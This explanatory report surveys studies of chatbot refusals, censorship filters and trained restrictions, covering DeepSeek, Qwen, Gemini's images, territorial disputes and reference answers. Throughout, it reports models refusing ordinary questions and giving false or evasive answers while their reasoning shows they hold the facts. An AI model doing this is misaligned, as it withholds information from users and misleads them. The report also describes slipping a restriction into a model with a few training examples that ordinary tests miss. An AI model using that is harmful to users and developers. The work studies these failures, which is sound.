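*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on sexuality and gender by comparing their answers to 864 opinion survey questions with survey results from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts asked how an average person from the country would respond, which is a question of fact. Others asked the model to imagine being from that country, or just asked the survey question.

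The researchers measured accuracy by how far an answer was from the survey average:

accuracy = 1 − (distance from the survey average / length of the scale)

Suppose a survey asks people to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, and their average answer is 2. A model that answers 5 is three points off on a scale that spans nine points, so its accuracy is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67.

The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as acceptance of LGBTQ+ people, domestic violence and gender equality. The models with full safety training refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of 47 everyday questions. They refused questions on LGBTQ+ topics most often, at 42%, although they were reasonably accurate when they answered. These refusals probably withheld useful information, such as from a gay traveller who wanted to know what attitudes to expect.

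By contrast, the models usually answered questions about gender equality, but often inaccurately, so they were more likely to mislead users on this topic.

Allam, the Saudi model, had the largest difference in refusal rates between sensitive and everyday questions, at 37.6 percentage points. GPT-5 had almost no difference and was the most accurate on sensitive questions. Allam's result might reflect Saudi norms, but safety training can have the same effect elsewhere. OLMo 3 32B, an American model, refused 35.7% of the sensitive questions when the researchers asked it in English to imagine being from the country.

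Asking in the local language made answers less accurate for nearly every model, by 0.05 on average. When asked in Arabic about attitudes in 14 Arabic-speaking countries, the models gave the same answer for every country on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English.

Local languages had no consistent effect on refusals. Models refused less often when the prompt asked them to imagine being a local person, and more often when it asked about the average person.

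Small differences in refusals between languages may also come from the scoring. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation, while those in English often began with "I cannot". The AI model that scored the answers missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start. Zahraei and colleagues also used an AI model to detect refusals and found that it made mistakes on long, hedged answers.

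### Factual questions about crime and group differences

There is much less evidence on how models answer factual questions about race, sex and sexuality than on how they handle criticism of governments. It is hard to find equivalents of Pan and Xu's tests for questions about crime rates by race, average differences between the sexes or the legal status of same-sex relations.

Such a test would need carefully written questions, because real questions often combine a fact with a conclusion. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) includes a sample question about why crime statistics differ between racial groups, and whether this is evidence that some groups are more prone to crime. A good answer would give the figures and explain why they don't prove that. A refusal would do nothing to correct the user's suspicion.

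The test would also need reliable reference answers. *BiasCause* (2025) includes a sample question about which sexual orientations are more likely to be "criminalized", and labels it inappropriate to answer on the grounds that sexual orientation has nothing to do with criminals. But criminalising a group means passing laws against it, and dozens of countries still outlaw sex between men. A test that followed the paper's reasoning would mark a model as biased for correctly stating this.

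In the same sample, any LGBTQ+ group counts as a correct answer for Germany in the 1920s. Paragraph 175, the German law of the time, applied to sex between men but not between women, so the test would count "lesbians" as correct even though it is wrong.

Some researchers remove refusals before comparing models. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) leaves out ten requests, including one for an argument against legalising same-sex marriage, so that all ten models in the comparison have answered the same set. This makes sense in a study of persuasive style, but the main results don't show which views some models declined to argue for.

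### Different answers for different users

A model's answer to a factual question can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 gave politically liberal answers to factual questions more often when the user seemed Hispanic rather than white, or female or non-binary rather than male. They gave conservative answers more often when the user seemed Black rather than white, or seemed older.

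Answers from Llama, an American model, and Qwen, a Chinese one, tended to lean the same way for the same groups, with a correlation of 0.81. This again suggests a cause that American and Chinese developers share, such as similar training text. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented Americans of different ages, jobs and backgrounds. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and the average across models was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1.

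Answers about race and crime were not unusually inconsistent. The consistency score was 0.87 for the effects of affirmative action and 0.88 for crime by illegal immigrants, while the lowest score was 0.82, for housing costs. The paper's discussion lists immigrant crime among the less consistent topics, but it had the second-highest score in the paper's own results.

Answers vary somewhat even when the same person asks twice. The researchers tested this with one person and one topic, genetically modified food, and most models varied less than they did across different people. A model that gave everyone the same false crime rate would still score perfectly on consistency. Some variation is also harmless, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about border security, comparing border documents to a library card.

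### Google's image generator

In February 2024, a measure against bias caused Google's Gemini chatbot to produce historically inaccurate pictures. It drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people. The images spread widely online, and the US executive order on "woke AI" later cited similar ones. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

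Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had adjusted the image feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players probably don't want players of only one ethnicity. But the adjustment didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

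The original aim was reasonable. No particular ethnicity is correct for a picture of someone walking a dog, so showing a variety of people does not make such pictures less accurate. But Google applied the same adjustment to pictures of German soldiers in 1943, which are accurate only if they show what those soldiers looked like.

The false pictures could mislead people more than the refusals did, because someone whose request Gemini refused would know that the picture was missing. Most adults would recognise a Black Viking as a mistake, but a child doing homework might not, and would be even less likely to notice an error about a less familiar period.

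Raghavan writes in his post that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to show any group or to create inaccurate historical images. That is plausible, since the results embarrassed the company. But he does not say how many images were inaccurate, or whether Google had retrained the model, changed its instructions or altered users' requests before they reached the model.

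## Where the restriction sits: missing knowledge, trained habit or service filter

Google did not say which part of Gemini produced the false pictures, and outsiders usually don't know why a chatbot's answer is wrong or missing. The model may never have learned the fact, perhaps because a government had censored its training text. The developer may have trained the model not to state a fact it had learned. Or a service filter may have removed the answer. The cause determines who else is affected and how hard the problem is to correct.

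### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a Karsenian company's chatbot leaves out Dana Orvik's bribery conviction, and the company has released the model's weights. A researcher can ask about Orvik in the app, on a downloaded copy of the model, and in other languages.

| Explanation | In the app | With downloaded weights | In other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong or missing, unless a web search supplies it | Wrong or missing | Possibly correct, if training text in that language covered it |
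| The developer trained the model not to state the fact | Wrong or missing, perhaps with an occasional correct answer | Much the same as in the app | Often less restricted, if the training had few examples in that language |
| A service filter removes the answer | Blocked or cut off | Correct | Depends on what the filter looks for in each language |

Running the weights privately can reveal a service filter, but it can't distinguish missing knowledge from a trained habit, because both are properties of the weights. Comparing answers across languages can't reliably distinguish them either. If the conviction appears in the model's English answers but not in its Karsenian ones, the training data may have covered Orvik only in English, or the developer may have trained the restriction mainly in Karsenian.

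Asking the same question many times helps more. If the model mentions the conviction in one answer out of twenty, it has probably learned about the case. But many ministers resign over bribery, so one correct answer could be a lucky guess. An answer that mentioned the contractor's confession would be much harder to explain as a guess.

A single chatbot can have all three problems, so finding a filter doesn't show that the model behind it is unrestricted.

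### Filters in five Chinese chatbot services

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, NDSS 2026 security conference) tests five Chinese services for filters. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger censorship. In March 2025 they put each question to each service five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They recorded the data exchanged between the services and the browser so that they could tell a block by the service from a refusal written by the model.

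The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once, and the stage at which it blocked most often.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% | The answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% | The answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% | The answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% | The question (74%) |
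| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% | The question (89%) |

Some services also blocked between those two stages. Almost a third of Kimi's blocks came after it had searched the web but before it had written anything. The researchers chose questions that were likely to trigger restrictions, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are blocked.

When Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so on all five attempts. But of the 349 questions that had at least one answer blocked, only 29 had every answer blocked. This makes sense if the filter reacts to the text of each answer, which varies between attempts.

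Blocked answers are the clearest evidence that the model was able to answer. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model wrote that Xi Jinping was the country's leader and president, but the user saw only a message about a connection problem and a warning about inappropriate content. For DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the model had usually written most of its answer before the service removed it.

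The filters also worked differently depending on the language. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when the researchers asked in English, but usually answered both in full when they asked in Chinese. A researcher who tested only the app could have concluded that Qwen's model was more restricted in English, when the filter caused the difference.

Users often can't tell why an answer is missing or cut short. DeepSeek's app doesn't show whether the filter or the model declined a question, and Baidu-Chat sometimes displays only the first word or two of an answer. The blocking also affects users outside mainland China. In shorter tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, Ablove and colleagues found that the filters worked the same way.

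Filters caused most of the plain refusals in DeepSeek's app. The service blocked 230 of about 1,200 attempts, while the model itself wrote 36 refusals. But the study was designed to count blocks, so it can't show how often the answers that got through were slanted or false. A Doubao model refused nearly all of Liu and colleagues' requests about political activity in China, so Doubao's low figures in the study are not evidence that its model answers freely.

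One of the unblocked answers was false. When the researchers asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, one of the five answers denied the dismissal and described a normal rotation of officials. The other four reported the dismissal, so the information was in the model. However, the one given as an example in the paper says an official announcement cited "lifestyle issues", when the government gave no public reason.

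### Restrictions that stay in the weights

Naseh and colleagues compared apps with downloaded models. They gave QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 did not answer properly. When run privately, QwQ clearly refused only 13 of them. The same model's answers were much more restricted in Alibaba's own web chat, which points to a filter or some other addition to the service.

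R1's restrictions, by contrast, were in its weights. It openly refused in only 2.7% of its restricted answers, so counting refusals would have missed nearly all of the restriction. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock reply favourable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and gave no history of the movement.

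R1 showed no sign of restriction when it translated and summarised articles that China had censored, but it gave the stock replies to direct questions about the same subjects. A keyword filter would have reacted to the sensitive words in both cases.

When the researchers translated the questions, R1 restricted 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain this pattern, since R1's training data almost certainly contained far more about Chinese politics in English than in Farsi. DeepSeek may have trained the restriction mostly in Chinese and English. However, the researchers did not check whether the Farsi answers were correct.

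### What DeepSeek's written reasoning shows

R1 usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this to look for facts that appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on each one. For comparison, they included 20 less sensitive topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

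Only 12 of the 646 topics were blocked outright. DeepSeek's API returned an error message for four of them and a blank reply for eight. For another 72 topics, or about 11%, the reasoning included words from the question but the final answer included none of them. This happened most often with topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and never with the comparison topics.

The test is simple to apply but crude. An answer can fail even if it discusses a protest at length, because it doesn't repeat the words in the question, while an answer that repeats them all can pass despite leaving out the arrests. R1's stock reply about Taiwan would pass because it mentions Taiwan. The 11% estimate of how often R1 suppresses information could therefore be too high or too low.

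Qiu and colleagues also tried to work out what R1 would have written without restriction. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated its reply as the expected answer. R1's actual answers contained words such as "transparency", "data" and "fact" less often than the expected answers did. On broad topics, they more often contained words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

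This comparison is weaker evidence because V3 is a different model with its own typical wording, and it received R1's reasoning as a new request. V3 may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning as a piece of writing, which would explain why "review", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the words most often missing from R1's answers.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model has learned, for several reasons:

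- It is text that the model generates, like the answer, and not a record of the calculations that produced the answer. It can contain mistakes and guesses.
- A word in the reasoning may come straight from the question. If someone asks R1 about a protest in a named town, the town's name will probably appear in the reasoning even if R1 has never learned about the protest.
- A model may drop a claim from its answer for a good reason, such as doubt about whether it is true.
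- The reasoning can be empty even when the model has learned the facts. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 skipped its reasoning altogether in its restricted answers.

Specific facts in a model's reasoning are better evidence that it has the relevant knowledge than keywords repeated from the question. Before QwQ declined to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, its reasoning included the death of the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the declaration of martial law and the crackdown of 3–4 June 1989, none of which was in the question. The final answer omitted these details and recommended "authoritative, region-appropriate sources".

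Skipped reasoning might be a sign of a trained restriction. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined 300 answers from a smaller version of R1, half of them refusals. The model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the answers without reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed the party's position, so skipped reasoning justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that an answer was restricted.

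### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

A trained refusal may be meant to prevent harm rather than to censor, especially if the request is dangerous as well as political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two motives. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts from censored tweets and from a collection of prompts about China that they adapted to other countries. They then replaced each prompt with a mild question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics.

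The mild question no longer contains a harmful request, so the researchers count refusing to answer it as censorship. They use the word more loosely than Pan and Xu do.

| Model | Refused the original prompts | Refused the mild questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 26% | 12% |
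| OLMo 7B | 21% | 2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 7% |

Every model refused the mild questions much less often, so most of the original refusals depended on what the prompts asked for, not just their subject. Yadav and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek as actively censoring.

The 27% refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B is misleading, though, because it excludes the 87% of mild questions to which the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The model refused only 3.5% of all the mild questions, a lower rate than GPT-4o's.

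DeepSeek's version of R1 refused 12% of the mild questions, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from, refused only 1%. DeepSeek made this version by training Llama further on R1's outputs, and that extra training is the likely cause of the difference. The paper doesn't break down the mild questions by country, so these figures don't show whether the restriction concerned China in particular.

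In another test, the researchers erased the information that a prompt was political from the internal signals of two small models. Refusals fell from 63% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo. This suggests that the political subject contributed to the refusals, but erasing a concept can also damage a model in other ways. The same change completely disabled Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe text.

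The test also measures only whether a model is willing to answer, since a model that replies "yes" to a mild question could still give a stock answer to the next one.

### Do restricted models hold the missing facts?

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hidden knowledge. The researchers tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. For reference answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an American model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model check them.

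The Qwen models often made false statements but sometimes answered the same question correctly. For example, one answer about Uyghur culture praised the government's protection of Uyghur traditions, while other answers to similar questions described restrictions on the language and religion.

Occasional correct answers could be guesses, so the researchers also tried to bring out more of what the models had learned. The smaller Qwen model normally supplied 26% of the reference facts over ten attempts at each question. After further training on material unrelated to the sensitive subjects, it supplied 73%. That material could not have taught the model these facts, so the model must have learned nearly all of them earlier or inferred them from what it already knew.

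The models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When asked to judge answers for accuracy, they did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini. A model that had never learned the facts would have had little basis for telling which of its answers were false.

These results make trained habit a much better explanation than missing knowledge for many of the false answers. They don't show what share of all restricted answers comes from trained habit, because Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that tended to produce a mix of true and false answers. If censors had erased a protest from the web before Alibaba collected its training text, questions about it would probably not have produced that mix, so the researchers would have excluded them.

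The smaller model still missed 27% of the facts, perhaps because it never learned them or because the restriction partly survived. None of the techniques tested removed all the false answers, although the best ones also worked on much larger models, including a later version of R1.

### Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek-R1

eWeek reports that Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version with open weights.

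Perplexity tested its model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, according to the accompanying page, *R1 1776*. People and AI judges measured how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity states that the model remained as good as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. It also describes the model's information as accurate, but a test of evasion can't establish that.

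Perplexity made R1 1776 by retraining R1 on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics. The retraining could have taught the model facts as well as removed a habit, so R1 1776 does not prove that R1 had already learned those facts. Naseh and colleagues provide better evidence. They got R1 itself to give full answers to 97.9% of their 10,030 questions without changing its weights, so the content of those answers could not have come from Perplexity's retraining.

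On a set of 600 questions, R1 1776 never refused or gave a stock reply. Yet GPT-4.1 rated R1's recovered answer more accurate than R1 1776's 58% of the time, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. R1's answer made neither mistake.

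The judges only chose the better of two answers, so this doesn't show how often either model was wrong. The researchers were also comparing their own technique with a competing one. Still, the example shows that removing a restriction can replace a visible gap with a false biography. In this case the errors made the dissident seem more prominent, the opposite of what a Chinese censor would want.

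### What a company inherits with a downloaded model

A downloaded model keeps its trained habits and gaps in knowledge but comes without the developer's service filter, so the developer's app is a poor guide to how the model will answer when a company runs its own copy.

Results for one model may not apply to related models. DeepSeek-V3 restricted 13% of the questions that R1 restricted. Results also differ between studies of the same model. Naseh and colleagues found restrictions in only 0.15% of answers from the 70B version of R1, whereas Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. The two studies used different questions, so a company can't rely on either result for the questions its customers will ask.

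Compressing a model can bring a restriction back. Companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, which makes the models cheaper to run. Rager and colleagues found that the full-precision 70B version of R1 1776 answered questions on all ten groups of sensitive topics that a compressed version refused. Perplexity had evaluated the full version but was running the compressed one in its public API. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A company therefore needs to test the exact version its customers use, in the languages those customers use.

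Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a restriction. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and some of the restriction spread to other sensitive subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. Because so few examples were needed, a developer could also introduce a restriction accidentally by training on another model's outputs without checking them.

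Testing can show a company that its model has a restriction, but it usually can't show why. Rager and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a refusal the developer intended from one the model learned by generalising from other training.

How far a company can correct a distortion depends on its cause. A service's operator can adjust or remove a filter without changing the model. Further training can weaken a trained habit, but R1 1776 shows that the company must then check the new answers for accuracy as well as for refusals.

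If the model never learned a fact, the company has to supply it through new training text or a web search. Search won't help if a filter then removes the answer. The Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested often found foreign sources that China blocks, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. But in 28 of the 33 conversations in which DeepSeek's search returned a Wikipedia page, the service blocked the reply.

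## Whether answers should follow local rules, and who decides what is accurate

A company that retrains a restricted model has to decide what the corrected answers should be. Researchers who score a model's accuracy face the same problem, because every score depends on a reference answer. If that answer is wrong or one-sided, an accurate model can get a low score.

### Where reference answers come from

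Testers usually take reference answers from an encyclopedia, agreement among models, official records or experts. The table compares these sources on three questions, two of them about the invented country Karsenia and its former minister Dana Orvik.

| Source | When did police arrest Orvik? | Which country does Crimea belong to? | Is Karsenia a democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Good if an article exists and cites a record | Can describe control, recognition and claims separately | Reports how others classify the country |
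| Agreement among models | Weak, since models can learn the same wrong date | Varies with the language and the models chosen | Shows the usual opinion in training text |
| Official records | Usually best, unless the state hid the arrest | Each government's records support its own claim | Poor, since most governments call themselves democratic |
| Expert judgement | Useful if records conflict | Can explain the law, but rival governments may reject it | Best, if the experts state their definition |

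An arrest has one correct date, even if nobody can establish it. Police who hold someone in secret may record the arrest weeks late, and a relative's account may then be more reliable than the police record.

Checking answers against a good reference can still miss errors if the scorer ignores the relevant detail. When Noels and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, they told the judging model that years and places did not have to match, so a wrong arrest date would not have counted as an error.

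Official sources can work well for uncontroversial facts. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has 2,000 questions on subjects such as Chinese law, health and discrimination. The researchers drew on search engines, Wikipedia, experts and official Chinese websites, including those of the *People's Daily* and Xinhua. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 73 out of 100, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-Max at 63, although Alibaba helped create the test. But the researchers left out political questions to avoid "social controversy", so a high score doesn't show that a model is accurate about politics.

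The Crimea question is harder because "belong to" has several meanings. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, while most other countries consider it part of Ukraine. A chatbot can get both of these facts right or wrong, but which country ought to have Crimea is a legal and moral judgement.

A database that allows only one country per place hides these distinctions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives two examples from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. It lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, and Loaita Cay, in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim the cay. The paper's solution is to drop such questions or accept Wikidata's choice.

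Government sources do not settle what is accurate either. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* compares Russian and Ukrainian state media on the 2014 referendum in Crimea. The Russian articles emphasised turnout and a vote of 96–97% for "reunification", while the Ukrainian ones described an "illegitimate annexation" under military pressure. A chatbot can accurately report that officials announced 97%, but it would mislead readers if it presented the figure as a measure of what Crimeans wanted without mentioning the military presence.

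Whether Karsenia is a democracy depends on the definition, as it does for China. Researchers can test whether voters can replace the government by checking whether opposition parties may stand, officials count the votes honestly and losers leave office. How much cheating disqualifies a country as a democracy is a question of classification, and whether democracy is the best form of government is a question of value.

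The Oversight Board chose countries for its test partly by expert classification. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, rated all five restrictive countries "not free" and all five permissive places "free". Freedom House publishes its scores, but it has long received much of its funding from the US government, so a Chinese or Saudi official might reject its ratings. A chatbot can partly avoid this dispute by naming the source. The truth of the statement "Freedom House rates Karsenia 'not free'" doesn't depend on one's opinion of Freedom House, although a chatbot that quoted only Karsenia's critics would still give a slanted answer.

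Some correct answers depend on the user's country, such as emergency telephone numbers, while others, such as the date of Orvik's arrest, are the same for everyone. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a question of the first kind, "What is your country's name?", which has different correct answers for users in Korea, China, Japan and the United States.

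### Disputed territories in 49 languages

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested whether models give the same answer about a territory in each claimant's language. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked which claimant each one belonged to, in English and in the main language of every claimant country. This produced 726 questions in 49 languages. For the 161 territories where the list named a single controlling country, they used that country as the reference answer.

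The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the controlling country. The researchers tested whether several instructions could reduce or increase the difference between languages.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Asked in the controlling country's language | Asked in rival claimants' languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 14 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 7 |
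| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 20 |

These figures are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current models. They also leave out useful parts of the answers. When the researchers asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia but mentioned that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and mentioned that the annexation was illegal. The instructions required it to pick one country, which made the two answers look more different than they were.

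Li and colleagues argue that answers about territory should not vary by language, because one country's claim excludes another's. This is persuasive for questions about who controls a territory, since readers in London and Buenos Aires should learn the same thing about who runs the Falkland Islands. However, a model that named the country with the better legal claim could lose points if another country had troops there. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-4 chose Israel for the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic, though it mentioned each time that most countries consider the area Syrian.

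Sometimes any answer that names a single country is misleading. Six governments claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and several occupy different islands. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, but "China" in simplified and traditional Chinese. When the researchers supplied English documents, the answers in Chinese changed to Vietnam, even though the documents were mostly neutral.

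### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Newer models' answers also vary by language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how far GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, with one statement in each pair favouring Russia and the other Ukraine. Each model scored each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 responses.

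The balance for a language is the models' average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus their average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, meaning that the models agreed more with the pro-Ukrainian statements on average. The difference was largest in Ukrainian, at −70, compared with −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

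Chupilkin then matched the languages to countries. The models tended to be more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries where the public liked Russia more (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and less favourable in the languages of countries that gave Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 countries).

Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging may have entered the models' training text, but did not trace it there. The models' weaker grasp of some languages might explain part of the pattern. A model that understands little Sango may give less extreme scores, which would bring the balance closer to zero and make the model look more favourable to Russia. This is less likely to explain the result in Russian or Mandarin's −43, since the models have far more training text in those languages.

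These scores do not measure accuracy. Some of the statements are about values, such as whether Western sanctions are justified. The pair about Crimea concerns whether Russia's historical ties and Ukraine's recognised borders are each a legitimate basis for a claim. A model could reasonably give some weight to both, and the correct score cannot be looked up in an encyclopedia.

### When a reference answer takes a side

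A reference answer can itself be a political position, as in tests about Taiwan. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and in traditional Chinese characters. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and avoid evasions and phrases such as "One China principle". An answer could therefore fail for accurately reporting that Beijing insists on that principle.

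Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias. But the paper's results show that five models passed or failed the same questions in both languages, which leaves 12 that differed. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant, with five passes in Chinese and one in English (p = 0.046). An exact version of the same test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125.

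The February paper suggests that Chinese developers may have deliberately trained models to promote Beijing's position to English speakers. Ko's later paper, *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), offers a simpler explanation. It tested a model from the American company Nvidia on the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" (People's Republic of China). The model gave "yes" a probability of 91% in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. The earlier test did not use simplified characters, so the traditional ones may have led the Chinese models to give answers closer to Taiwan's position.

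The wording was identical in both scripts, and similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. The model can't be right in both scripts, so checking for contradictions like this can reveal errors without a reference answer, even if the tester and the developer disagree about which answer is correct.

In the October paper, Ko also criticises the scoring rules of the earlier test. Under these rules, 182 answers from two versions of the Nvidia model failed, but 132 of them did not assert Beijing's position. Most of the 132 attributed the claim to Beijing or denied it. Some failed only because "Taiwan is not part of the PRC" contains the forbidden words "part of the PRC". The rules worked much better for one version of Alibaba's Qwen, since 206 of its 211 failed answers did assert Beijing's position.

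Ko recommends scoring facts, such as who governs Taiwan, separately from opinions about who should decide its future. Ko proposes checking the facts against the constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name), but concedes that no reference is neutral. Beijing could object that its own constitution calls Taiwan part of China's territory. A researcher can establish who governs the island without either document by checking who collects the taxes, runs the elections and commands the army there.

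### The case for following local rules

People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about which facts and opinions a chatbot should provide. One view is that communities may set their own limits on speech, and that a foreign company has no right to overrule them. People who live with the consequences of speech are often better able to judge its dangers. For example, a parliament might reasonably ban insults to a religion if such insults have set off riots in its country. A company in California would not suffer if the ban were lifted and violence followed.

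A chatbot that follows local custom, using the local dialect and polite forms of address, is more useful and need not be less accurate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. Such effects could justify a country's wish to adapt foreign chatbots, but they are also a reason to worry about who decides what the adapted versions will say.

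A community's wishes may differ from its government's. If Karsenia's government bans reports of Orvik's conviction, citizens cannot properly consent to the ban, because it hides the information they need to judge it. Defenders of local rules can reply that nobody elected the technology company either. This reply is stronger when an elected parliament has debated the rule openly and the public can still criticise it, and it is stronger for a ban on insults than for a ban on reporting a court's verdict.

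Adapting a model to a local culture doesn't necessarily make it more accurate about that culture's disputes. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) audits four models, built from the same base and trained for different language communities, on narratives such as the denial of atrocities at Bucha. It warns against assuming that cultural alignment protects a model from disinformation.

Laws against Holocaust denial need not make answers less accurate. Nazi documents, physical remains and testimony from survivors and perpetrators establish that the Holocaust happened, and historians in countries that do not ban denial reach the same conclusion. Russia also describes its restrictions on speech about the army as a law against false information, but without comparable evidence. A company should therefore check independently whether a statement is false, even if the law bans it as false.

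### Human-rights standards

The Oversight Board argues that companies should follow international human-rights standards when local law conflicts with them. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek, receive and share information. The Board also cites the UN's guiding principles for business. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when they face conflicting requirements. Principle 19 covers harm linked to companies through their business relationships, so an AI developer would have some responsibility for information that its customers' products withhold.

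One advantage of these standards is that no single company or country wrote them. More than 170 countries have joined the covenant, and a UN committee publishes interpretations of it. The committee says that political speech deserves strong protection and that laws punishing criticism of the government are incompatible with the covenant.

Critics can point out that the covenant does not bind every country. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have not joined. Article 19 also permits legal limits that are necessary to protect reputations, national security, public order, health or morals, and a government can claim that almost any restriction serves one of these aims. The UN committee's position on Holocaust denial is also unclear. In 1996 it found that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, but in 2011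 it wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant.

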